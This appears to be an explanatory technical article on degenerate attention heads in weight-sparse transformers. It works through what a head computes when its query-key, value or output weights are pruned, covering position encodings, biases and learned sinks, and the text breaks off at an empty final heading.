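# Degenerate attention heads under extreme query, key, value and output weight sparsity

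## What do a head's four weight matrices do, and what does it mean for a head to be degenerate?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head takes a weighted average over the tokens so far and adds a function of that average to the network's running state. Each head has four matrices of trainable weights. Some researchers now train transformers with nearly all weights forced to zero, because such networks are easier to understand, and this may leave a head with most or all of one matrix set to zero. The head may then be degenerate, meaning that it either counts every token equally in its average regardless of the text, or picks out tokens but adds no information from them to the running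 state.

### One head in full

The residual stream is the model's running state, a vector at each token whose coordinates are the residual channels. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It starts as the token's embedding. Attention layers and MLP layers (blocks of neurons that work on one token at a time) then alternate, each reading from the stream through a linear projection and adding its result back. Whatever a layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. A head therefore interacts with the rest of the network only through the vectors it reads and the vector it adds.

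Attention in these models is causal, meaning that token $i$ can draw on itself and on earlier tokens but never on later ones. Let $x_i$ be the row vector, with $D$ coordinates, that the head reads at token $i$. A head with $d$ attention channels first computes a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q + b_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K + b_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V + b_V.$$

The three matrices have $D$ rows and $d$ columns each, and the biases $b$ are constant vectors. The head then scores each visible token $j \le i$ by the match between the query at $i$ and the key at $j$, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

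$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}.$$

Last, it averages the values with these weights and multiplies by $W_O$, which has $d$ rows and $D$ columns:

$$o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j\Big) W_O.$$

The vector $o_i$ is the head's whole contribution at token $i$. Textbooks usually stack the averaged values of a layer's heads and apply one large output matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals a sum in which each head has its own block of that matrix. We can therefore consider one head's block of $W_O$, and what that head adds, separately from the other heads.

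Some models include a learned sink, a trainable number $\beta$ for each head that adds $e^{\beta}$ to the softmax denominator. The attention weights on real tokens then sum to less than one, and the head can put most of its attention on the sink instead of on any token.

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ enter this calculation only through the scores. Multiplying out the dot product gives four terms:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top} + b_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top} + x_i W_Q b_K^{\top} + b_Q b_K^{\top}.$$

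The first term compares the contents of two tokens. The second depends only on the content of token $j$, so it is the same for every $i$. The other two don't depend on $j$, so they shift all the scores at token $i$ equally, and the softmax cancels the shift. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) and *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) both conclude that removing the key bias changes nothing. However, this cancellation requires an ordinary softmax. In a model with a learned sink, the sink's score doesn't shift with the others, so the key bias still affects the total attention the tokens receive, though not how it is divided among them.

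$W_V$ and $W_O$ have no influence on the weights $a_{ij}$ of their own head. With the definition of $v_j$ written in, the output becomes

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O \; + \; \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\Big)\, b_V W_O,$$

where the product $W_V W_O$ acts on each token's vector separately. Elhage and colleagues draw the general lesson: the choice of tokens to move information from is separable from what the head reads there and how it writes the result. Interpretability researchers speak of the QK circuit ($W_Q W_K^{\top}$) and the OV circuit ($W_V W_O$), terms that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out in the same row-vector notation. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) adds that the QK half is the easy one to inspect, since anyone can plot an attention pattern, while the OV half is opaque. For degenerate heads this has an awkward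 consequence. Uniform attention shows up on a plot at once, but a head that writes nothing can have a perfectly ordinary attention pattern.

Both products are also sums over attention channels. Channel $c$ contributes to the content comparison only if column $c$ of $W_Q$ and column $c$ of $W_K$ both have nonzero entries, and it carries content from a token only if column $c$ of $W_V$ and row $c$ of $W_O$ both do. Every channel meets these conditions in a dense model, but a channel can fail them in a very sparse one.

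### Why researchers force most weights to zero

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into steps that a person can follow. This is difficult in dense networks because each neuron connects to thousands of others and most neurons seem to serve many unrelated functions. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes training a network with many more neurons but only a few dozen connections for each. The hope is that the circuit for a given task, meaning the small set of channels, neurons and connections that suffices for it, then becomes small enough to read. According to the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the main attraction is certainty, because setting most weights to zero makes the interactions sparse by construction and leaves no stray connections between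 features that merely share neurons.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models of this kind on Python code. The architecture follows GPT-2, typically with 8 layers, a width of 2048 residual channels, a head dimension of 16 and a context of 256 tokens. All weights and biases are sparse, including the token embeddings, and the sparsest models keep about one weight in a thousand (a density of 0.001). The sparsity comes from top-k masking. After each optimizer step, they keep the same fraction of largest-magnitude entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. At most points in the network, including the queries, keys and values, they also zero all but roughly the largest quarter of the activations, so the formulas above apply to the entries that remain. Most of the models have no positional embeddings, and some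 have learned sinks.

At equal pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than in dense ones, averaged over a set of simple hand-made tasks. A replication on natural-language text, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found smaller circuits on two of its three tasks and a weaker, mixed result on the third. Single weights also appear easier to interpret in sparse models. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a short description of when a given weight matters, then tested the description on fresh text. The descriptions passed for about 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues and about 10% in a second sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. The sampled weights came from MLP layers,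 so the result is not direct evidence about attention heads.

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters as a remaining challenge.

In a model of width 2048, one head's slice of $W_Q$ has 2048 × 16 = 32,768 entries. At a density of 0.001, the average slice would keep about 33 of them, or two per attention channel. Some heads can keep more than others, because top-k masking fixes only the total for the whole matrix. Gao and colleagues also tried not to zero a value if that would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero values, so slices in their models can be fuller than this average suggests.

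### When a head counts as degenerate

A circuit for closing Python strings shows what each matrix does. A string must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and a single head in layer 10 of one sparse model handles this with one query-key channel and one value channel. An earlier MLP layer produces two signals at the opening quote. The head uses one, which is positive for any opening quote, as a key, and the other, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, as a value. The last token's query matches the key, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type to the last token, where $W_O$ writes it in a form that later layers can use to predict the closing quote.

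If the key weights in that channel were zero, the formula implies that the head would spread its attention evenly over all $n$ visible tokens, and the quote's signal would arrive with the right sign but at $1/n$ of its size. If the value weights were zero instead, the head would still attend to the quote but transmit no signal from it. Losing the query weights need not do any harm, because the query in this circuit is practically constant. When Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value across the pretraining distribution, the loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they zeroed the head's output. A head with a constant query can still select tokens by content, through the second of the four score terms.

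A head is degenerate when its attention or its output no longer depends on the input. A head with constant attention is a uniform head if all visible tokens get equal weight, and a fixed-pattern head if the weights depend on token positions. A head whose output is zero or constant is a non-writing head.

| What has happened to the head's slices | Attention weights | What the head adds | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
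| Query-key weights gone | Equal over visible tokens, or set by position if the architecture puts position into the scores themselves | A fixed average of the values, which still varies with the text | Uniform or fixed-pattern head |
| Value weights gone | Can still vary with the text | The constant $b_V W_O$, or nothing if $b_V$ is zero | Non-writing head |
| Output weights gone | Can still vary with the text | Nothing | Non-writing head |
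| Slices nonempty but without a common channel | Constant, if queries and keys fail to meet | Nothing or a constant, if values and outputs fail to meet | Whichever of these names fits |

Biases and sinks complicate these cases. A key channel with no query weights can still affect attention scores if its query bias survives. In a model with a learned sink, the constant in the second row varies with how much attention the sink absorbs, so even a head without value weights may pass on a little information about the text.

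The case in the last row is easy to overlook because counting nonzero weights doesn't reveal it. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) distinguishes a network's actual sparsity from its effective sparsity, which also counts as removed any surviving weights that no longer connect to the output. *Connectivity Matters* (2021) reports a case in which just over 99% of the weights were zero, but the network's effective density was a hundred times lower than that figure implies. These figures describe whole networks after pruning, and a transformer that keeps training between masking steps may behave differently.

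Degeneracy in this sense is narrower than some related ideas from work on dense models. Researchers call a head dormant when zeroing it makes no difference on some kind of text. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment on Llama-2-7B, a dense model, in which the effect of zeroing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. Such a head has working weights, but they have little effect on one of the two sources. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) calls a head lazy when the average entropy of its attention exceeds 90% of the maximum, meaning its attention is close to uniform. A uniform head without a sink would meet that test, but so could a head with intact query and key weights. A fixed-pattern head that always attends to the previous token would not meet it.

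A head can also attend uniformly in an extracted circuit without being degenerate in the full model. In the replication on natural-language text, one head in the full model attends strongly from the last token to a person's name. Pruning the model to extract a circuit for the same task removed all of that head's query and key channels, so its attention in the circuit is uniform. The circuit still works because the head's remaining value channels respond strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else.

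No one has published a count of degenerate heads in weight-sparse transformers, so it is unclear how often training at extreme sparsity produces them. Such a count could be made from the model weights OpenAI has released, which include those of the 0.4-billion-parameter network that OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* makes available in runnable form. It is also unclear whether every degenerate head should count as a removed component. A head whose output weights are all zero seems to count as removed. The case is less clear for a uniform head, because it still writes something that depends on the text, and Gao and colleagues found one with nearly uniform attention that their model uses to count brackets.

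## What does a head compute when its query-key weights are pruned away?

A head without query-key weights still averages value vectors and passes the result through its output matrix, so its contribution to the residual stream still depends on the text. In the simplest case, attention is uniform and the head adds a running mean of the projected values. Surviving biases, the position encoding and a learned sink can each change this result, and in some combinations attention is not uniform.

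### Equal scores give a running mean

Number the tokens from 1, so that token $i$ sees $i$ tokens including itself. Suppose that the head's slice of $W_Q$ and its query bias $b_Q$ are both zero, and that the model puts no positional term into the scores. The query $q_i$ is then the zero vector at every token, and its dot product with any key is zero. The softmax turns each score of zero into $e^0 = 1$ and divides by the sum over the visible tokens, which is $i$:

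$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^0}{\sum_{l \le i} e^0} = \frac{1}{i}.$$

With these weights the head's output becomes

$$o_i = \Big(\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} v_j\Big) W_O = \Big(\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} x_j\Big) W_V W_O + b_V W_O.$$

Zeroing $W_K$ and $b_K$ instead has the same effect, because a dot product is zero when either vector is zero. Once either matrix and its bias are zero, any weights left in the other matrix don't affect the output. They also receive no gradient, which matters for whether the head can recover.

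The mean $m_i$ of the first $i$ values can also be written as an update of the previous one:

$$m_i = m_{i-1} + \frac{v_i - m_{i-1}}{i}.$$

If one value channel is 4, 0 and 2 at the first three tokens, the head's mean for that channel is 4, then 2, then 2. New values move the mean less as the context grows, and at token 256, the end of the context in most of Gao and colleagues' models, the newest value moves it by only 1/256 of the difference between that value and the previous mean. The order of the earlier vectors doesn't affect the mean, but shuffling the words of a text could still change the output of a head in a later layer, because the vectors there already contain information that earlier layers gathered from preceding tokens.

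### A constant key and a constant query have different effects

If pruning removes all of a head's key weights but leaves its key bias, every token has the same key, $b_K$. Each query then gives every token the same score, so the softmax makes the head's attention uniform, at least with an ordinary softmax and no rotary embeddings (a position scheme described below).

A constant query doesn't. If $W_Q$ is empty and $b_Q$ is not, the score of token $j$ is $b_Q k_j^{\top}/\sqrt{d}$, which differs from key to key. Leaving out what cancels, the attention weights are

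$$a_{ij} = \frac{g_j}{\sum_{l \le i} g_l}, \qquad g_j = \exp\!\Big(\frac{b_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\Big).$$

The factor $g_j$ depends only on token $j$, so if one later token gives a quotation mark five times the weight of a comma, every later token does too. The head computes a running mean weighted by content. It can pick out quotation marks or names, but not different things at different points in the text.

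*Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) describes an architecture that deliberately adds a query-independent term to the attention scores. Each head computes one number from each token's vector and adds it to every score that token receives, which multiplies the token's attention weight by the same factor for every query before normalization. During training, this number came to approximate the token's average score from the ordinary query-key product, more closely in deeper layers. Ordinary heads apparently compute, in part, a preference for certain tokens regardless of the query, and a head with a constant query can still express that preference.

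Namazifar and colleagues measured how differently constants in keys and constants in queries affect a model's accuracy. They took versions of RoBERTa-large, a dense language model, trained for text classification and replaced either the key biases or the query biases throughout the model with random numbers between −5 and 5. Accuracy on a sentiment task stayed at 96.4% with random key biases but fell to 70.1% with random query biases. On MNLI, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy stayed at 90.6% with random key biases and fell to 41.0% with random query biases.

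In a weight-sparse model, the best evidence comes from Gao and colleagues' string-closing head. Holding its query constant raised the loss by only about 18% as much as zeroing the head's output did, so by this measure the head keeps over four fifths of its value. If pruning removed all its query weights but left a bias of the right sign and size, the head should close strings almost as well as before. If pruning removed the bias too, the head would attend uniformly. The comparison uses loss averaged over the whole pretraining distribution, so it doesn't show how much a constant query raises the loss at tokens where a string is about to close.

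A constant query can also come from weights. If a residual channel has the same value at every token, a single surviving entry of $W_Q$ that multiplies it acts like a bias. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves more generally that, for inputs without normalisation, the weights can reproduce any effect of query and key biases that the softmax doesn't cancel, provided the input has a constant direction. An empty slice is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a constant query to be zero, so both the bias and the typical input need checking.

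Two extracted circuits could both show a head without query channels even though the heads do different things, because methods differ in how they delete channels. Gao and colleagues freeze a deleted channel at its mean over the pretraining data, and their method can delete a query channel while keeping the matching key channel. The head then has a constant query and may still select tokens. The replication *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* sets deleted channels to zero instead, so a head with no remaining query channels attends uniformly.

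### What the position scheme leaves behind

Some transformers include position information in the input vectors to each head, so it affects the attention scores only through $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Others build it into the score calculation, where some of it can still affect the scores after both matrices are pruned away.

In a model without positional embeddings, such as most of Gao and colleagues' models, a head with an empty query-key slice computes the plain mean of the value vectors it can attend to. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proves that in such a model, even a head with all its weights can't always attend to the current token or always to the previous one.

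If some key weights survive, a head can have a looser preference for early or late tokens. Gao and colleagues observed key channels that grow steadily through the context, so that the head attends more to recent tokens. The replication found the reverse in a circuit for choosing between "him" and "her". One query channel there is always negative, and so is the key channel it multiplies, whose magnitude roughly shrinks from token to token. Their product is largest near the start, so the head attends mostly to the beginning of the prompt. This is close to a fixed pattern, but the replication's author notes that the keys of a similar head in another circuit only roughly follow position, and that the explanation of that head is probably missing something.

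With absolute position embeddings, the model adds a vector $p_i$ for each position to the token's embedding. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, review how the dot product then expands into four terms, which pair content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. A head that reads only position keeps just the last of these,

$$p_i W_Q W_K^{\top} p_j^{\top},$$

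and its attention is a fixed function of $i$ and $j$. Pruning is unlikely to produce this cleanly when content and position share the same residual channels, because a weight that reads a channel reads both. It could happen more easily in some of Gao and colleagues' earlier models, which kept learned position vectors in separate, read-only channels. If all of a head's surviving query and key weights are attached to those channels, the head has a fixed pattern although neither slice is empty. If no weights survive, absolute embeddings have no way into the scores and the head is uniform again.

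A head with a constant query can still attend by position if its keys depend on position. In GPT-2, a token called the attention sink draws a large share of attention whatever the text. (This sink is an actual token, unlike the learned sink in the softmax denominator.) *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces it to a learned query bias, the first MLP layer's transformation of the positional encoding, and structure in the key projection. Architectures that lack any one of these also develop sinks, so none of the three is necessary. GPT-2 is dense, but the calculation doesn't require query weights, so a pruned head with a query bias and a few well-placed key weights could produce a sink in the same way.

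ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, puts position directly into the scores. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, subtract a penalty from each score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. The penalty per token is a slope $m$ that they fix before training, and in a layer of eight heads the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256 by halving. With the query-key product at zero, the penalty alone decides the pattern:

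$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{-m(i-j)}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{-m(i-l)}}.$$

With its query-key weights pruned away, a head that uses ALiBi's linear distance penalty computes an exponentially fading average of the value vectors. In a long context, the current token gets a share of $1 - e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the slope of the penalty. At a slope of 0.5, that is about 39%, the token before it gets 24%, and the last ten tokens together get over 99%. At a slope of 1/256, the average is much closer to uniform. In a context of 256 tokens, the newest gets 0.62% and the oldest 0.23%, compared with 0.39% each under equal weights. Two heads in the same layer can therefore compute very different averages after losing the same weights. These percentages don't depend on the head dimension $d$, because Press and colleagues do not divide the penalty by $\sqrt{d}$.

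The T5 model learns a number for each distance between tokens and adds it to the attention score, with long distances sharing a number. A T5-style head without query-key weights keeps any distance preferences these numbers encode, so its attention need not fade smoothly with distance.

Rotary embeddings work by multiplication. Su and colleagues group the channels of each query and key into pairs and rotate every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The angles partly cancel in the dot product and leave a rotation that depends only on the distance $i-j$. Rotating a zero vector gives zero, so a head with no query-key weights and no biases is uniform here too. When both biases survive without the weights, however, the score is

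$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_c A_c \cos\big((i-j)\,\theta_c + \varphi_c\big),$$

where $c$ runs over the channel pairs, $\theta_c$ is the angle per token, $A_c$ is the product of the lengths of the two biases within the pair, and $\varphi_c$ is the angle between them. The result is a fixed pattern that depends on distance alone. Since the rotation mixes the two channels of a pair, a query bias in one channel can meet a key bias in the other.

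How far this head's attention departs from uniform depends on which channel pair keeps its biases. With 16 channels and Su and colleagues' standard angles, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token, so its effect on the attention scores repeats about every six tokens. The slowest pair takes about 20,000 tokens to complete a turn, and over 256 tokens it usually leaves attention almost flat. The rule that key biases don't matter also fails under rotation, because a constant key varies once it is rotated by a different angle at each position. If $W_K$ is empty but $W_Q$ and a key bias survive, the current token's content can still influence which distances receive the most attention.

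Trained rotary heads sometimes become purely positional. *Round and Round We Go!* identifies heads in the dense model Gemma 7B that always attend to the current token or always to the previous one, mostly using the fastest-rotating pairs of dimensions. These heads weren't pruned, so they show which patterns the rotary mechanism can produce, but not how often a sparse head would keep the weights needed to produce them.

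Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, use a compact formula for fixed patterns that covers most of these cases:

$$a_{ij} \propto e^{\alpha(j) + \rho(i-j)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a preference for particular positions and $\rho$ a preference for particular distances.

| What remains in the scores | $\alpha(j)$ | $\rho(i-j)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
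| A constant query and keys that depend only on position | The score of position $j$ | 0 |
| ALiBi penalty | 0 | $-m(i-j)$ |
| T5 distance term | 0 | The learned number for that distance |
| Rotary embeddings with both biases | 0 | The sum of cosines |

Li and colleagues fitted this formula to the heads in a dense 124-million-parameter model whose attention varied least from one input to the next. These heads spread their attention more widely than others in the same layers, with 19.0% going to the latest 64 tokens, against 40.7% for the others. Their attention was thus closer to uniform than to a steep ALiBi decay. The selection method partly explains this, because diffuse attention tends to have low variance.

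### A learned sink scales the mean down

In a model with a learned sink, the softmax denominator also contains the term $e^{\beta}$. When all scores are zero, each token then gets

$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{i + e^{\beta}},$$

as if the context contained $e^{\beta}$ extra tokens with values of zero. At $i = 10$ and $\beta = 2$, each token receives 5.75% of the attention and all ten together 57.5%, with the sink taking the rest. By token 100 the tokens' share has risen to 93%. The head still weights all tokens equally, but its output starts small and approaches the true mean as the context grows.

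A large enough sink makes the head compute something closer to a sum than a mean. At $\beta = 7$ the sink adds as much to the softmax denominator as about 1,100 tokens, so over a context of 256 the weight per token falls by only about a fifth, from 1/1,098 to 1/1,353. The head's output is therefore nearly proportional to the sum of its values, and $W_O$ can make up for the small scale. A uniform head without a sink can't approximate a sum this way, because its weight per token halves by the second token.

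Constant keys are also less harmless in the presence of a sink. Suppose $W_K$ is empty, a key bias survives, and the query still depends on the text. All visible tokens share one score, $c_i$, and each gets

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{c_i}}{i\,e^{c_i} + e^{\beta}}.$$

The tokens still receive equal attention, but the query at token $i$ determines how much they receive in total. When $c_i$ is far below $\beta$, the head is nearly off, and when it is far above, the head outputs the full mean. The head isn't degenerate, because its total attention depends on the input even though it weights the tokens equally.

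Gao and colleagues describe a similar switch in their bracket-counting circuit, where a head in layer 4 uses a strong sink as a threshold. Its query encodes the depth of list nesting, and the score is large enough to overcome the sink only inside a nested list. They don't say that this head lacks key weights, but the formula implies that this kind of thresholding doesn't need them. The head in layer 2 that does the counting has constant keys and nearly zero queries. Either property would be enough to give the tokens equal weights, but the small queries also keep the share of attention lost to the sink from varying with the text.

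### Nearly uniform heads

Pruning may leave a head with a few small query-key weights instead of none. *Transformer Normalisation Layers* notes that multiplying all scores by a positive factor acts like a change of temperature: the smaller the factor, the more evenly attention spreads. There is no threshold at which a head becomes uniform. For small scores, a first-order expansion of the softmax gives

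$$a_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{i}\big(1 + s_{ij} - \bar{s}_i\big),$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is the average score in the row. The head's output is then the running mean plus a small correction, which is the covariance between scores and values over the visible tokens, multiplied by $W_O$. If one token scores 0.1 above 255 others that are all equal, it gets 0.43% of the attention instead of 0.39%. For half the attention it would need a lead of $\ln 255$, or about 5.5. With 16 channels the score is the dot product divided by 4, so the dot product itself would have to lead by about 22.

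One surviving channel can be enough for a head to attend selectively, as the string-closing head shows. But with one channel the score is $q_i k_j/\sqrt{d}$, so the keys rank the tokens in one order for the whole text. A larger positive query sharpens the preference for tokens at the top of that order, a negative query reverses the order, and a query of zero makes the head's attention uniform at that token. Whether such a head is nearly uniform depends on the size of the products, so it can't be determined from the number of surviving weights alone.

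Attention scores can also be exactly zero when some query and key weights survive. Gao and colleagues' models keep only the largest quarter of activations in queries and keys separately, so a score is zero if no channel survives in both. As a rough estimate, if each of a head's 16 channels survived with probability 1/4, independently for queries and keys, a given channel would survive in both with probability 1/16. The chance that no channel did would be $(15/16)^{16}$, or about 36%. The true share could be very different, because training favours queries and keys that work together, so the channels aren't independent.

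A token with a score of zero still receives attention, because its factor in the softmax is $e^0 = 1$, which is more than a token with a negative score gets. The row becomes uniform only if all its scores are equal, as happens when the cut-off removes the entire query. The cut-off ranks the channels of all heads in a layer together, so a head whose queries are always smaller than those of the other heads could lose its whole query at nearly every token. It would then attend uniformly at those tokens even though its weights are intact.

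The same competition can make a head without key weights select tokens by content. If its key consists of a single bias entry, the cut-off removes that entry at tokens where other heads have many large key entries and keeps it elsewhere. The key then takes one of two values depending on the text, and a nonzero query can give them different attention scores. This can happen only if more than a quarter of the layer's key entries are nonzero before the cut-off, since otherwise the cut-off never removes the bias. An empty slice of $W_K$ therefore guarantees uniform attention in these models only if the key bias is also zero.

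## What is left of a head when its value or output weights vanish?

Unlike a head without query-key weights, which still passes on an average of the text, a head without value or output weights usually passes on nothing about the text, however selective its attention is. It may still write a constant vector, though in a model with a learned sink the size of that vector can vary with the input.

### No output weights

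If a head's slice of $W_O$ is zero, the head adds exactly nothing at any token:

$$o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j\Big) \cdot 0 = 0.$$

The output projection may have a bias, but that bias belongs to the whole layer and doesn't depend on any head. The head's query, key and value weights, its biases and its sink can now take any value without changing $o_i$. *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks* (2020) describes the same effect in LeNet, a small image classifier, where pruning one layer can disconnect weights in earlier layers from the output.

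In Gao and colleagues' models, a silent head (one with no output weights) can still affect other heads in its layer. All heads in a layer share the activation cut-off, so large queries, keys or values in the silent head can push another head's below it. When this happens, deleting the silent head would change the model's output.

### No value weights

If $W_V$ and the value bias $b_V$ are both zero, every value is the zero vector and the head again adds nothing. If only $W_V$ is zero, every token has the same value, $b_V$. A weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, provided the weights sum to one, so with an ordinary softmax

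$$o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\Big)\, b_V W_O = b_V W_O.$$

Namazifar and colleagues prove that, in general, softmax attention passes the value bias through unchanged, whatever the attention scores are. A head whose value weights are all zero therefore outputs the same vector whether it attends to a quotation mark or a name.

Because this vector never changes, it can move into the layer's output bias $b_O$:

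$$b_O^{\text{new}} = b_O + \sum_h b_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)},$$

where $h$ runs over the heads in the layer. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, part of a software library for inspecting transformers, does this by default, on the grounds that it makes no difference which head a constant came from. After this step, a head without value weights adds exactly nothing, and the model computes the same function as before.

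Dropping the constant without moving it can change the model's output. When Namazifar and colleagues set all value biases to zero and ran 100 sentences through the model, some entries of the final hidden state changed by more than 1 in RoBERTa-base and by more than 0.1 in RoBERTa-large. Randomising the value biases did more damage. It cut RoBERTa-large's accuracy to 49.1% on the sentiment task and 31.8% on MNLI, which is about chance and lower than with random query biases. These experiments changed every attention layer of a dense model at once, so the effect of a single head's constant could be far smaller.

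Few heads in a very sparse model are likely to have such a constant, because Gao and colleagues sparsify the biases too. A layer with 128 heads of 16 channels each has 2,048 value biases, and at a density of 0.001 only about two of them would be nonzero. Most heads that lost all their value weights would then write nothing. This estimate assumes that biases are as sparse as weights and no more likely to be nonzero in these heads than in others.

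The activation cut-off can also make the head's constant output vary. As with a lone key bias, it may remove the value bias at some tokens and keep it at others. The head then writes $b_V W_O$ multiplied by the share of attention on tokens where the bias remains, and this share can depend on the text.

### A learned sink turns the constant into a signal

A learned sink takes some of the attention, so the weights on the tokens no longer sum to one. Let $Z_i = \sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}$ be the tokens' part of the softmax denominator. A head with a value bias but no value weights then writes

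$$o_i = \frac{Z_i}{Z_i + e^{\beta}}\; b_V W_O.$$

The head always writes in the same direction, but the scores determine the amount, which lies between zero and one times the constant $b_V W_O$. At token 256 in a model with $\beta = 7$, the head writes 19% of the constant if all scores are zero, and 75% if one score is 8 and the rest are zero. The amount therefore indicates whether anything in the context matches the current query.

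This is much less than an intact head can convey. If the string-closing head had a sink and a value bias but no value weights, it could signal that a string is open but not which quotation mark should close it.

For some tasks an on-off signal is enough. The thresholding head in Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit only has to write a positive number inside nested lists, which a value bias could in principle supply. If its keys are constant as well, so that every token has the score $c_i$, the head writes half of its constant when

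$$c_i = \beta - \ln i.$$

The threshold falls as the context grows, by about 2.8 between token 16 and token 256, so a head built this way would switch on more easily later in a text.

If the query-key weights and their biases are also zero, the head outputs a fraction $i/(i + e^{\beta})$ of the constant, which depends only on the token's position. At $\beta = 5$, this fraction rises from 0.7% at the first token to 63% at token 256. The head is degenerate because its output doesn't depend on the text, but it gives later layers a rough measure of the token's position in the context. In a model without positional embeddings, the input doesn't otherwise contain this information.

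With a sink, folding the value bias into the output bias is no longer exact, because it adds the full constant at every token, whereas the head would add only part of it. This affects the runnable network that OpenAI released, which has learned sinks and was used for the bracket-counting results. The model with the string-closing circuit has no sinks.

### Value and output weights that don't meet

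A head can be silent even if neither slice is empty. Take a head with four attention channels in a model with three residual channels:

$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.2 & 0 \\ 0.7 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$W_V$ writes to channels 1 and 2, but $W_O$ reads only channels 3 and 4. The product $W_V W_O$ is therefore zero, and the four surviving weights have no effect. A value bias in channel 1 or 2 would also have no effect, but a bias of 0.5 in channel 3 would be multiplied by the weight of 1.2 and add a constant 0.6 to the second residual channel. In a model with a sink, it would add a varying fraction of 0.6 instead.

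An experimental function in TransformerLens replaces $W_V$ and $W_O$ with another pair that has the same product, chosen so that $W_O$ only rotates vectors and $W_V$ does all the scaling. For the head above, the new $W_V$ would be entirely zero, so this case differs little from an empty slice.

Chance alone would rarely produce a complete mismatch in a head with an average number of weights. At a density of 0.001, each channel has about two value weights and two output weights, so most channels would have both. The odds change once a head has only a few channels left on each side. Suppose that the surviving channels are a random selection from 16:

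| Channels with value weights | Channels with output weights | Chance that none match |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.008% |
| 4 | 4 | 27% |
| 2 | 2 | 76% |

Training doesn't select channels at random, and a channel with weights on both sides can help the model in a way that a half-connected one cannot, so the true chances of a complete mismatch are probably lower. Gao and colleagues also don't let an attention channel have fewer than four nonzero values. If this rule applies separately to each channel's value weights and output weights, a complete mismatch can't occur, but if it applies to only one side, the other can still be empty.

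### Value weights that read an empty channel

Even a matching pair of value and output weights transmits nothing if the value weight reads a residual channel that is always zero. A channel is always zero when the token embeddings are zero there and no earlier layer writes to it. A head whose value weights all read such channels behaves like a head with no value weights.

This is most likely in the first attention layer, because only the embeddings have written to the residual stream by then. Gao and colleagues use a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, so at a density of 0.001 each residual channel has about two nonzero embedding entries on average. If those entries fell at random, about 13% of the channels would have none. Later layers would have fewer empty channels, since each attention or MLP layer can write to some of them.

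Whether an empty channel stays empty depends on the normalisation that each layer applies before reading the stream. LayerNorm, a common choice, subtracts the average over all channels. If the stream at some token is $(3, 1, 0, 0)$, LayerNorm turns each zero into about −0.82. Because this value changes with the other channels, a value weight that reads an empty channel would carry some information about the text. RMSNorm only divides by the root-mean-square size of the vector, so zeros remain zeros. Gao and colleagues chose RMSNorm for this reason, so value weights that read empty channels are useless in their models.

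In the reverse case, a head writes only to channels that no later layer reads. RMSNorm has the opposite effect here, because it lets the head's output change the scale of the channels that are read. If the head adds 2 to the last channel of $(3, 1, 0, 0)$, the root-mean-square size rises from 1.58 to 1.87, and every other channel shrinks by about 15% when the next layer reads it.

### Counting the weights that no longer matter

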